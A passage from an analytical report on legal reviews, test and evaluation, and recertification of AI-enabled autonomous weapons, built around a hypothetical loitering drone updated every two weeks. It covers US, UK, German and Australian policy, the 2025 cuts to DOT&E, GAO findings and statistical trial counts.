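Experts disagree about whether good results are enough. Buchan argues that without a sound technical explanation of why a system tells civilians from combatants, its record may be "more luck than judgement". The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a trained model, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. The British position is more practical, because a strict demand for explanations would rule out most trained models. But its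 reliability depends on how closely the tests match the battlefield. A model that learned to associate tanks with churned mud could pass every test on muddy ground, and the lawyer could not detect the flaw from its score.

When the technical evidence is insufficient, Buchan suggests that reviewers restrict a weapon to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to direct human control at all times. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, reviewers may have to reject the weapon. Constant human control is impractical for a loitering drone that has to work through jamming, so reviewers would realistically have to either limit where it flies or reject it.

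### How the United States reviews weapons

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I and denies that Article 36 binds countries outside the treaty. It reviews weapons under its own policy and did so before the protocol existed. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough and published by the Lieber Institute, describes the system. Pentagon lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They then consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

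The loitering drone would probably pass all three questions easily. It carries an ordinary explosive, and a weapon that can attack tanks accurately in some places is not inherently indiscriminate, even if it makes too many mistakes on a busy road. Most of the protection for civilians therefore comes from the restrictions, which depend on the test evidence.

### When a software release makes a weapon new

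McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, an army's autonomous weapons no longer recognize the tanks, and the army needs an update, perhaps within hours. Lawyers have several competing tests for whether the updated weapon needs another review.

A Pentagon directive requires a legal review of all "new or modified" weapons. Read literally, that covers every release. Under the Army's narrower rule, a modification to a fielded weapon invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The tire update doesn't change the intended use, because the targets are still tanks, but it may change the effects. A model retrained on images of tanks covered in tires might start to flag civilian trucks carrying tires, and only testing would show whether it does. McKee and Colclough want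 the Army to define more strictly when retraining requires a new review.

Buchan also favors a threshold, which he calls a "material change". He argues that making a drone lighter to save fuel would not meet it, but altering defensive cyber software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would. These examples are easy to judge because neither involves retraining. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, by the British barristers' chambers Pump Court Chambers, offers a more useful test. Under that test, an update can make a system new if it changes how the system selects or engages targets, as the tire update does. British policy, as Buchan quotes it, is stricter and calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

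Australia's 2024 guide goes furthest, extending the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including in service. Buchan rejects continuous review as more than Article 36 requires. He may be right about the treaty, but the Australian approach, like the monitoring rule in the US directive, also covers changes in the enemy's behavior, which a review triggered only by modifications to the weapon would miss.

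The threshold tests share a practical weakness. A lawyer can't tell from a description of an update whether retraining has changed a weapon's effects, because that depends on how the weapon behaves. The regression test therefore has to come first. The original legal opinion could then include measured limits, and a release that exceeded them would go back to the lawyer. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting, whose report Buchan cites, supported part of this idea. They wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which a weapon had been reviewed, so they could recognize when it needed another review.

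For the loitering drone, the legal opinion might assume that the model wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles. If release 15, the one retrained on winter images, wrongly flags 2 percent, it would flag an average of 20 out of 1,000 civilian vehicles instead of 10. The lawyer should review that release again even though its list of targets is unchanged. A release that stayed within every limit could rely on the existing opinion, provided the test was large enough to distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent.

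McKee and Colclough argue that the Army's National Security Law Division, which reviews weapons centrally under current policy, cannot keep pace with battlefield changes. They propose letting legal advisers in units write preliminary reviews, letting regional headquarters review modifications to an approved base system, and creating a faster central board that uses AI to sort urgent cases.

Buchan's concern about battlefield reviews applies to the first proposal, since a unit's legal adviser may lack the technical knowledge and access to people who have it. An adviser whose commander urgently wants the update may also find it hard to refuse. Review at a regional headquarters looks like the better compromise, as long as the lawyers there receive the company's test data along with the software.

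### Britain's rules for dependable AI

JSP 936 covers object recognition, decision-support tools and mission tactics software as well as weapons, so it avoids the American uncertainty over whether command software is part of a weapon. It also requires each major organization within the ministry to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. When a system moves from development into operational use, the receiving organization's officer must understand and accept the risk. If the AI comes from abroad, the officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

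The level of approval required depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. The organization can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to defense-wide committees, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent under-secretary, a very senior civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Each organization's executive board must also send the under-secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

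Some of the technical duties would help a buyer directly. Developers must keep three separate sets of data, for training the model, for checking its progress and for verification by a separate team. Where possible, the verification data should be collected separately and include cases at and beyond the edge of the operating conditions. This makes it harder for a company to tune its model to the verification test. The policy also requires users to take part in testing software updates and retrained systems. It is clearer on this than the US directive, which doesn't mention retraining. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until the appropriate level has reviewed it.

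The UK Ministry of Defence nevertheless leaves important quantities undefined. The policy has no scale of dependability and lets teams depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point". A new ethical risk assessment is due after "material changes" to a project's scope or outputs, which raises the same problem as Buchan's threshold. One annual statement would cover all 26 releases of the loitering drone. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, JSP 936 requires continuing assurance whenever a model changes and monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but Britain still has no separate buying route for software or AI.

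The policy also warns that faults can accumulate with rapid releases, because teams plan and write the next version while others are still testing and monitoring earlier ones. It does not forbid this practice or require an alternative.

### Recertifying software that changes every week

In Germany, the defense ministry and three industry associations use the term "software-defined defense" for systems whose capabilities come mainly from software that developers can update separately from the hardware. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, examines what this means for certification. Armed forces keep large platforms for decades, but the researchers expect their software to change weekly and their AI models daily. If a full certification took three months, about 13 weekly releases would arrive before it finished.

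The white paper proposes incremental certification, in which a change to one module reopens only the parts of the assurance case that depend on it. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Engineers would divide the system into modules with documented interfaces and record which tests support which claims. After a change, software would trace the affected claims and retrieve their evidence, and engineers would repeat the relevant tests. People would stay involved, partly because someone has to be accountable for the result.

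This would save a lot of work on release 16 of the loitering drone, which only makes the battery display clearer. It would save much less on release 15, which retrains the recognition model and so reopens the claims about hitting armored vehicles and sparing ambulances, the most expensive claims to test. Sofia and colleagues themselves say that every retraining run can change behavior and needs fresh evidence. They also want simulations of the whole system, because some faults appear only when modules run together.

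Incremental certification is still a plan for military systems, and the white paper schedules a demonstration for 2027 to 2029. Engineers have used fortiss's modeling tools in automotive and aerospace work, but the institute still has to demonstrate them with continuous assurance on systems like those used in defense. It also offers to be a technical partner for this work, so it has an interest in governments adopting the approach.

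### The Geneva talks

Countries at a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

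A group of government experts had drafted a report listing elements for possible rules. In a working paper for the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep those elements and add two more. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Testers could check compliance by putting human figures in the drone's view and confirming that it never selects them. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, but a civilian truck the enemy has hired to carry fuel is a target only because of its use. If the accord included this restriction, release 18, which adds fuel trucks to the drone's targets, would need evidence that the model can tell army trucks from civilian ones.

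Buchan argues that a state must conduct a new legal review when its obligations under international law change, even if the weapon has stayed the same. Countries that joined a binding accord would then have to re-examine the autonomous weapons they already had in service, using test records that covered the new prohibitions. A nonbinding accord would not create that duty.

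## How a weapon is tested, and who checks the testers

The officials who approve a weapon and the lawyers who review it rely on other people's test results. In the United States, the company and the program office test a weapon first. Military test agencies then try it with ordinary troops, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the later tests and reports to Congress. This sequence suits weapons that change slowly. Each stage can provide some of the evidence that the loitering drone behaves as intended, but each also misses something about its trained recognition model.

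### The test plan

A working group of program staff and testers writes a test and evaluation master plan, or an equivalent strategy. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's main rule on operational and live-fire testing, requires the group to assess the risks, decide how much testing those risks justify, and list the data officials will need for each decision. The plan must also leave time to fix faults and check the fixes. DOT&E approves the plans for weapons on its oversight list.

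A good plan for the loitering drone would cover snow, fog and dust, vehicle columns that include ambulances, and jamming that starts mid-dive. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 28 master plans and strategies in fiscal 2025 and rejected one. It often attached conditions, commonly because a plan left out part of the operating environment, such as the arctic or the tropics. A reviewer who raised that objection early could have exposed the drone's trouble with snow long before release 14.

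However, a plan can only list conditions that somebody thought of. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that AI models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. Planners might vary the weather, terrain and time of day but not think to vary the mud around the tanks.

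Testers also tend to join too late to influence the purchase. Officials from nearly half the programs examined in *Weapon Systems Testing*, a December 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said they had not consulted testers while drafting the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiating with a contractor for models and data had sometimes taken an extra year. The loitering drone would go through 26 releases in that year.

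### Simulation and its validation

A simulation can fly the drone over thousands of roads in a night, in weather that a test range may not get all year. The company usually builds much of the simulation, and the program office and the testers then have to establish that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The most useful version connects the drone's real computer to an artificial camera feed. This setup would show, for example, whether a larger recognition model slows the boundary code that runs on the same computer.

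Validating a simulation means comparing its predictions with live results. Suppose a simulation predicts that a drone will recognize 95 percent of armored vehicles on clear days and 92 percent in snow, but in live flights it recognizes 94 and 71 percent. Testers can reasonably use the simulation for clear days but not for snow, and the close match on clear days is no evidence that the simulation is accurate in fog.

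A simulation is harder to validate when it is used to test a trained model, because whether an artificial snowfield is realistic enough depends on which details the model uses. Release 14 might respond mainly to a vehicle's outline, which the simulation reproduces well, while release 15 might respond mainly to the texture of snow on the hull, which it reproduces badly. Testers would therefore have to repeat at least some of the live comparisons after each retraining, even if the simulation had not changed.

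Programs often lack the money or the models for this work. DOT&E rejected one master plan and one detailed test plan in fiscal 2025, both because the programs had too few resources to validate their simulations. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a review of ranges, tools and staff, calls for a credible artificial range for autonomous systems. It also notes that recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two enemy-missile models that intelligence agencies had validated. If the Pentagon has so few validated models of missiles it has studied for years, it is unlikely to have good models of camouflage that an enemy has just improvised.

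### Developmental testing

The company and the government both run developmental tests, which look for faults and check the weapon against its specification. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that these tests can use prototypes that differ from the final product and that the manufacturer may run them itself. For the loitering drone, the tests would produce a list of faults and a set of scores, such as the share of armored vehicles the model recognizes at each distance.

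Those scores are meaningful only if the model has not already trained on the test images. The 2024 AI manual therefore divides the data into four sets:

- **Training data**, from which the model learns.
- **Validation data**, with which developers tune the model (a narrower meaning of "validation" than the one used elsewhere here).
- **Test data**, which developers and testers share so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
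- **Independent test data**, which have no item in common with the other sets and which the developers never see.

The fourth set gives the buyer the most protection. It must represent real operations and include examples unlike anything in the training data, so testers could add tracked ambulances. Britain's policy also reserves data for a separate verification team, but the American manual is more explicit about withholding a set from the developers.

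Even a secret test can become less informative when releases are frequent. Suppose the testers tell the company that release 15 mistook 12 of 40 tracked ambulances for troop carriers. The company needs to know this to fix the problem, but it will then collect more pictures of tracked ambulances and retrain until the score improves. After several rounds, the model could score very well on tracked ambulances but still do poorly on vehicles that the test set did not contain. The manual's partial solution is to make the independent set larger and more comprehensive over time, but the testers would have to add material faster than the company learned what was in it.

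Two other points in the manual matter for updates. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same images can produce different models, and testers have to examine the exact model that will fly. Developers may also compress or convert a model to fit a smaller computer, and the manual tells testers to consider whether this has changed its behavior. Two versions of the drone could therefore choose different targets even if the company truthfully reported that it had used the same training data for both.

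The Department of Defense manual also requires testing to keep pace with the AI model's development and to continue after fielding. For the loitering drone, that means a round of tests every two weeks. But the manual mainly covers models trained on labeled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover an aircraft that learned its maneuvers in a simulator or a command program built on a language model. If such a product were a weapon, the autonomy directive's general testing rules would still apply, but the manual's detailed procedures would not.

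Two guidebooks add advice on developmental tests. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) recommends measuring unexpected behavior and "calibrated trust", meaning whether operators trust the software as much as its performance justifies. The second, which the Department of Defense (2025) finished that September, covers autonomous systems and recommends continuous testing, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and "cognitive instrumentation", which records what the software perceived and decided as well as what the machine did. Such recordings could show that the drone spared an ambulance only because it failed to see it. An engineer would treat that as a serious warning, even though a simple tally would count it as a success.

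This is good advice because, as the Pentagon's developmental test office, DTE&A, explains, removing the human operator makes repeated evaluation necessary as a system's abilities grow. But GAO points out that test guidance is generally not binding, so a program manager who is short of time can skip the recordings.

### Operational testing

Each armed service has an agency for operational tests, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Trained users operate the weapon in realistic conditions, and the test is meant to use the version that will go into production or the field. POGO notes that the law bars the manufacturer from taking part, so company engineers can't stand behind the operator and quietly correct mistakes.

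In a test of the loitering drone, soldiers might launch it at decoy columns over several weeks while another unit jams their radios and disguises its vehicles. The agency would then judge whether the drone was effective, meaning that a unit could accomplish its mission with it, and suitable, meaning reliable, safe and possible to maintain. The test is also the best opportunity to check the claim that people can control the drone. Testers can measure how many bad attacks the operators notice and whether their stop commands arrive in time. They can also ask operators about workload and fatigue, which DOT&E says can often be measured only with surveys.

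Operational tests find many problems. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) fully effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, and 3 of 13 (23 percent) fully suitable, compared with 48 percent. These figures cover weapons of every kind, and one year's results are too few to establish a decline. Still, they are a good reason not to accept a company's demonstration in place of a test by ordinary users.

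Operational testing of a trained model has two main limits. Soldiers can fly only a limited number of missions, so they will see few of the rare situations in which the model might attack something forbidden. The next section covers the statistical question of how many missions would be enough. The results also apply only to the version tested, which a later release may have replaced by the time they are reported.

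DoD Instruction 5000.98 helps with this second problem by requiring a process for deciding which data from earlier events still count before testers combine them. That process includes reviewing whether later hardware or software changes have affected the data. Under this rule, testers could probably carry over release 14's boundary results to release 15, but not its recognition results. The instruction leaves that judgment to people, who need to know exactly what the company changed.

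### Live-fire testing

The government runs live-fire tests on systems configured for combat to find out whether a weapon does enough damage to its target and whether it can survive an attack. DOT&E approves the test strategy and the number of items a program buys for testing, according to *Major Capability Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University. Congress made these tests mandatory in 1986, after an Air Force colonel had struggled for years to have antitank weapons fired at a Bradley fighting vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition.

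For the loitering drone, the results would include the damage its warhead does to different vehicles. Testers would learn almost nothing from them about whether the drone chooses the right vehicle, since the warhead is equally effective against an ambulance. But warhead results stay valid longer than recognition results. If a new release doesn't change the warhead, dive angle or aim point, testers have little reason to repeat the warhead tests.

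This testing now covers cyberattacks and electronic interference as well as explosives, and the trained model matters more in these newer tests. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable and attributed the failures mainly to weaknesses against cyberattack. An enemy who could alter the drone's model file would not need to shoot it down. The manual also calls for measuring how models respond to deliberately misleading inputs, such as tires that an army might put on its tanks to disguise them. How a model handles one disguise is weak evidence of how it will handle another, so testers would have to keep inventing new disguises.

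### The report to decision makers

For a weapon on the oversight list, DOT&E assesses whether the testing was adequate and how well the weapon performed, then reports to the defense secretary and Congress. A major program generally cannot go beyond limited production, often about 10 percent of the total purchase, until this report is complete. The secretary may still buy the weapon after a bad report, so DOT&E's influence depends largely on other people reading its reports. POGO cites the F-35 fighter, which the Pentagon kept buying despite serious deficiencies.

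DOT&E considered the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 system evaluations that addressed the question in fiscal 2025. It judged 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate. Its reasons included systems being fielded before any operational test and differences between the tested version and the fielded one. Both problems are likely to become more common with companies that deliver quickly and keep changing their code. In 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems, the office did not have enough data for a full assessment.

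A report on the loitering drone would be most useful if it named the release and listed the conditions in which each finding held, instead of giving a single verdict of "effective". Commanders could then see that release 14 was effective on clear days but untested in fog, and the lawyers reviewing release 15 would have a baseline for comparison.

### How leading companies test

In a December 2025 report, GAO compared Pentagon policy with how successful companies develop complicated products. These companies design, test and produce in repeated cycles. They first aim for a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers would find useful, and then improve it using customers' feedback. Their engineers test on digital twins, virtual copies of a product kept current with data from the real one. They also use digital threads, records that link a product's design, production and test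 data.

GAO looked for four practices in the rules: involving testers early, testing in cycles, using digital twins and threads, and collecting users' opinions throughout. It found some of them in the rules for buying software and meeting urgent needs. The practices were largely missing from the rules for major programs and for the faster "middle tier" route, which together account for most weapons spending. GAO also found no evidence that the eight programs it reviewed had used the practices in their testing.

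Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until someone had signed the final report. If the signature took six weeks, the company that makes the loitering drone could send out three more releases with a fault that the testers already knew about. GAO does not blame testing for most delays, though. It calls test results the "canary in the coal mine" because they reveal that a program's original promises were unrealistic.

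GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly that the Pentagon and the services write these practices into policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, that the Navy use formal agreements to get users' feedback. In an August letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees wrote that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

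The case for testing in cycles is strong, particularly for companies that already work that way. But the commercial practice of shipping a basic product and repairing its faults later is less suited to preventing prohibited behavior, because a later release cannot undo an attack on an ambulance. A minimum viable drone might reasonably be unable to recognize trucks, but it must be able to avoid ambulances, so some tests have to come before the first delivery, however quickly the later cycles run.

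Working closely with developers also puts testers' independence at risk. DOT&E wants to greatly reduce or eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use companies' own data where it can. This could avoid many duplicate flights. But the company would supply more of the evidence on its own product, and its engineers would learn more about how the government tests. A sensible compromise would be to tell the company about faults as soon as testers find them, while keeping the independent data secret and reserving some flights for the operational test agency.

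### DOT&E's work and the 2025 cuts

Somebody outside the program has to make sure that such compromises do not favor the company or the service that wants the weapon. Congress created DOT&E for this purpose in 1983, after rifles had jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun had failed tests. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The services usually run the tests, while the office reviews the plans, watches the tests and checks whether the data support the conclusions.

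On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) lists the civilian posts before and after the order. The last row totals GAO's figures.

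| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other accounts start from different numbers because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, a defense official put the staff at 94 people, 82 of them civilian and 12 military. The difference of 24 between the two counts of civilians is unexplained, but the counts may be from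 different dates.

The total of 89 is 37 short of the authorized 126, probably because GAO's table omits offices that the reorganization abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the Pentagon eliminated two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defense and one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It is therefore probably fairest to measure the cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, with a later recovery to 45. The recovery restored few of the posts that would matter most to the loitering drone. The land warfare group went from 19 posts to 5, and the directorate that covered emerging technologies was one of the two eliminated.

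The number of programs DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. POGO reports a drop from 251 to 152, but it leaves out programs that DOT&E oversees only for live-fire testing. Not every removal was a response to the staff cuts. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight.

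Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programs per authorized civilian post before the cuts to almost four in January 2026. This is a crude measure, because not every post belongs to an "action officer", the person who assesses individual programs. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that action officers said they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Because a contractor manages the archive of test data, they also lost access to it for about two months when the Pentagon stopped a support contract. An official comparing release 15 with release 14 during those months might not have been able to find the earlier results.

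The autonomy directive adds to this work by having DOT&E direct the extra tests for each new operating state. Suppose the office oversaw ten weapons that each received 26 releases a year. If only a third of those 260 releases needed a decision, DOT&E would make about 87 decisions a year, as many as the individual test plans it approved for all weapons in fiscal 2025. It could delegate some decisions or set standard tests in advance, but someone would still have to read the results.

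### The argument over the cuts

Hegseth's memo gives duplication and delay as the reasons for the cuts. It cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", says these functions slowed the delivery of the best weapons, and estimates savings of more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's spokesman said the change would also give the services and combatant commands greater trust.

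Part of this argument has support outside the administration. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) that DOT&E was valuable but burdensome, and that scaling back its expanded scope "might make some sense". The services also have test agencies, so some duplication is plausible. But the memo does not identify the redundant functions, and a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that it omitted who had conducted the study and how the Pentagon had arrived at 30 people and $300 million.

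Most of the $300 million in savings must come from contracts, because cutting 96 civilian posts would save that much only if each cost more than $3 million a year. Much of DOT&E's money had gone to outside organizations such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose staff supplied technical expertise. The Pentagon cannot easily replace them with testers from the military services, particularly in AI. DOT&E says that evaluating AI-enabled systems requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis.

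Critics mainly object to the loss of independence. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, argued that a program office or manufacturer may not disclose that a test went badly, and that a service's own test agency may lack the influence to get faults fixed. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail". DOT&E published 43 reports in fiscal 2025, but that does not show whether he was right, because Hegseth's order came almost eight months into that year. GAO concluded more cautiously that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly the office can oversee testing, and increase the risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO did not identify a weapon in which this had already happened.

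A smaller office might not even speed up purchases. The law still requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major programs, and fewer reviewers can mean a longer wait. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop raised the possibility of both delays and shortcuts by the services. Some programs may avoid the wait by staying off DOT&E's oversight list. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle-tier route, a problem discussed later under rapid buying.

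Congress has tried to protect the office's funding. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to do the job, and the fiscal 2027 request was the first under that law. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August argued that GAO's findings showed the Pentagon was not meeting the requirement. The $300 million that Hegseth expected to save is about 0.6 percent of the roughly $54 billion the Pentagon requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027. Better testing would pay for itself if it kept even a small share of that money from going to drones that did not work.

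The lawmakers also complained that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. The reports matter because the office has few other ways of making a service respond. LaPlante said that in the past, DOT&E published its findings, journalists reported them and Congress paid attention. Removing the reports weakens that pressure even if every test continues.

### Ten AI projects

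Like DOT&E, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is short of people to check military AI. The division, which helps projects follow the department's AI principles, had authority to hire 10 people but had filled only 3 of the posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines how far projects follow six "responsible AI tenets" that the Pentagon adopted in 2021. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, but they come from a memo and are not binding in the way a directive is.

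GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, whose uses included finding targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The answers appear in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026):

- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
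- Three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the project after fielding.

The first answer is the least worrying, because a team has to look for risks to identify them. It would be more useful to know how carefully the other four teams had looked. The second could reflect a difference in paperwork or a serious omission, and the survey answer does not show which. The third matters most for software that keeps changing. A buyer would learn through monitoring after fielding that release 15 had started to confuse ambulances with troop carriers, and a team that has not arranged this monitoring by delivery may find it hard to add later.

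GAO's survey is good evidence that these gaps exist in some projects, but its sample of ten is too small to establish how common they are. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so GAO surveyed fewer than 3 percent of them, and it chose them from selected parts of the department. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

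GAO recommended that the Pentagon define how its responsible-AI forum should work and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to do both but was unlikely to fill the vacant posts, according to GAO. NPR reported that the Pentagon had made neither change by October 22.

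## How many trials a claim needs, and what an update does to the evidence

An operational test can include only a limited number of missions. The number needed depends on the failure rate the buyer wants to rule out.

To test the claim that the loitering drone does not attack ambulances, we can count each approach in which an ambulance comes into the camera's view as one trial. The trial is a failure if the recognition model flags the ambulance as a target, and clean if it does not. Testers can use real ambulances because the drone can fly without a warhead and with its dive switched off.

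### The count for a single release

Suppose the model flags a fraction p of the ambulances it meets. The chance of one clean trial is then 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly ask for 95 percent confidence, which means that a drone with a failure rate of p or worse should have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean run. The number of trials therefore has to satisfy

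(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which is the same as n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers because ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

After a hundred flights without a failure, testers can use the formula to rule out failure rates above about 3 percent, provided an ambulance was in view on every flight. If an ambulance was in view on only ten of the flights, they can rule out only rates above 26 percent.

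One percent is a lenient standard. A fleet that met 1,000 ambulances could attack ten of them and still comply. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation method that has not been empirically validated, requires testers to fix the acceptable rate before the test. That is a good rule, because testers who set the rate after 299 clean trials may choose 1 percent only because their results support it.

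A test that allows no failures is also hard on good products. A drone that flags 0.5 percent of ambulances, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials cleanly. Even one that flags 0.1 percent would fail about a quarter of the time. Testers can instead run a longer test that tolerates one failure. The condition then covers the chance of either no failures or exactly one:

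(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

For the 1 percent claim, this raises the number of trials from 299 to 473. The drone that flags 0.1 percent of ambulances would pass this longer test 92 percent of the time.

Testers have to choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan for 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473 trials, they give the drone two ways to pass. A drone with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

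The figure of 473 also applies only if the company leaves the software unchanged after the failure. Most companies would want to fix the fault, and the fixed software is a new version with no trials of its own. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no upper limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

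### Why testing alone cannot show very small failure rates

The best-known calculations of this kind come from civil aircraft and cars, where the acceptable failure rates are far lower. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a maximum allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

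*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the clean-trial formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than just show that it is below a limit.

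Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because tests first reveal the faults that cause failures most often, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less.

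A well-funded test program can still support claims of 1 percent or even 0.1 percent, so this work does not make testing a drone hopeless. Military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects a force from its enemy also introduces faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

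The number of trials needed becomes impossibly large when the claim covers a whole war. If a fleet will meet 50,000 ambulances and the ministry wants to expect no more than one wrongful attack, the failure rate must be no higher than 0.002 percent. Showing that takes about 150,000 trials without a failure. The buyer therefore has to narrow the claim, for example by adding a run-time monitor that limits where the model's mistakes can lead to an attack.

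### Carrying old trials over to a new release

If testers start over with each of the 26 releases in a year, the 1 percent claim takes 7,774 trials a year and the 0.1 percent claim takes 77,870. A range that can stage 20 approaches a day would need 15 days to run the 299 trials that the 1 percent claim takes for each release, one day more than the gap between releases.

Repeating the test every two weeks also gives bad software more chances to pass. A release with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing. If all 26 releases were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass would be 74 percent.

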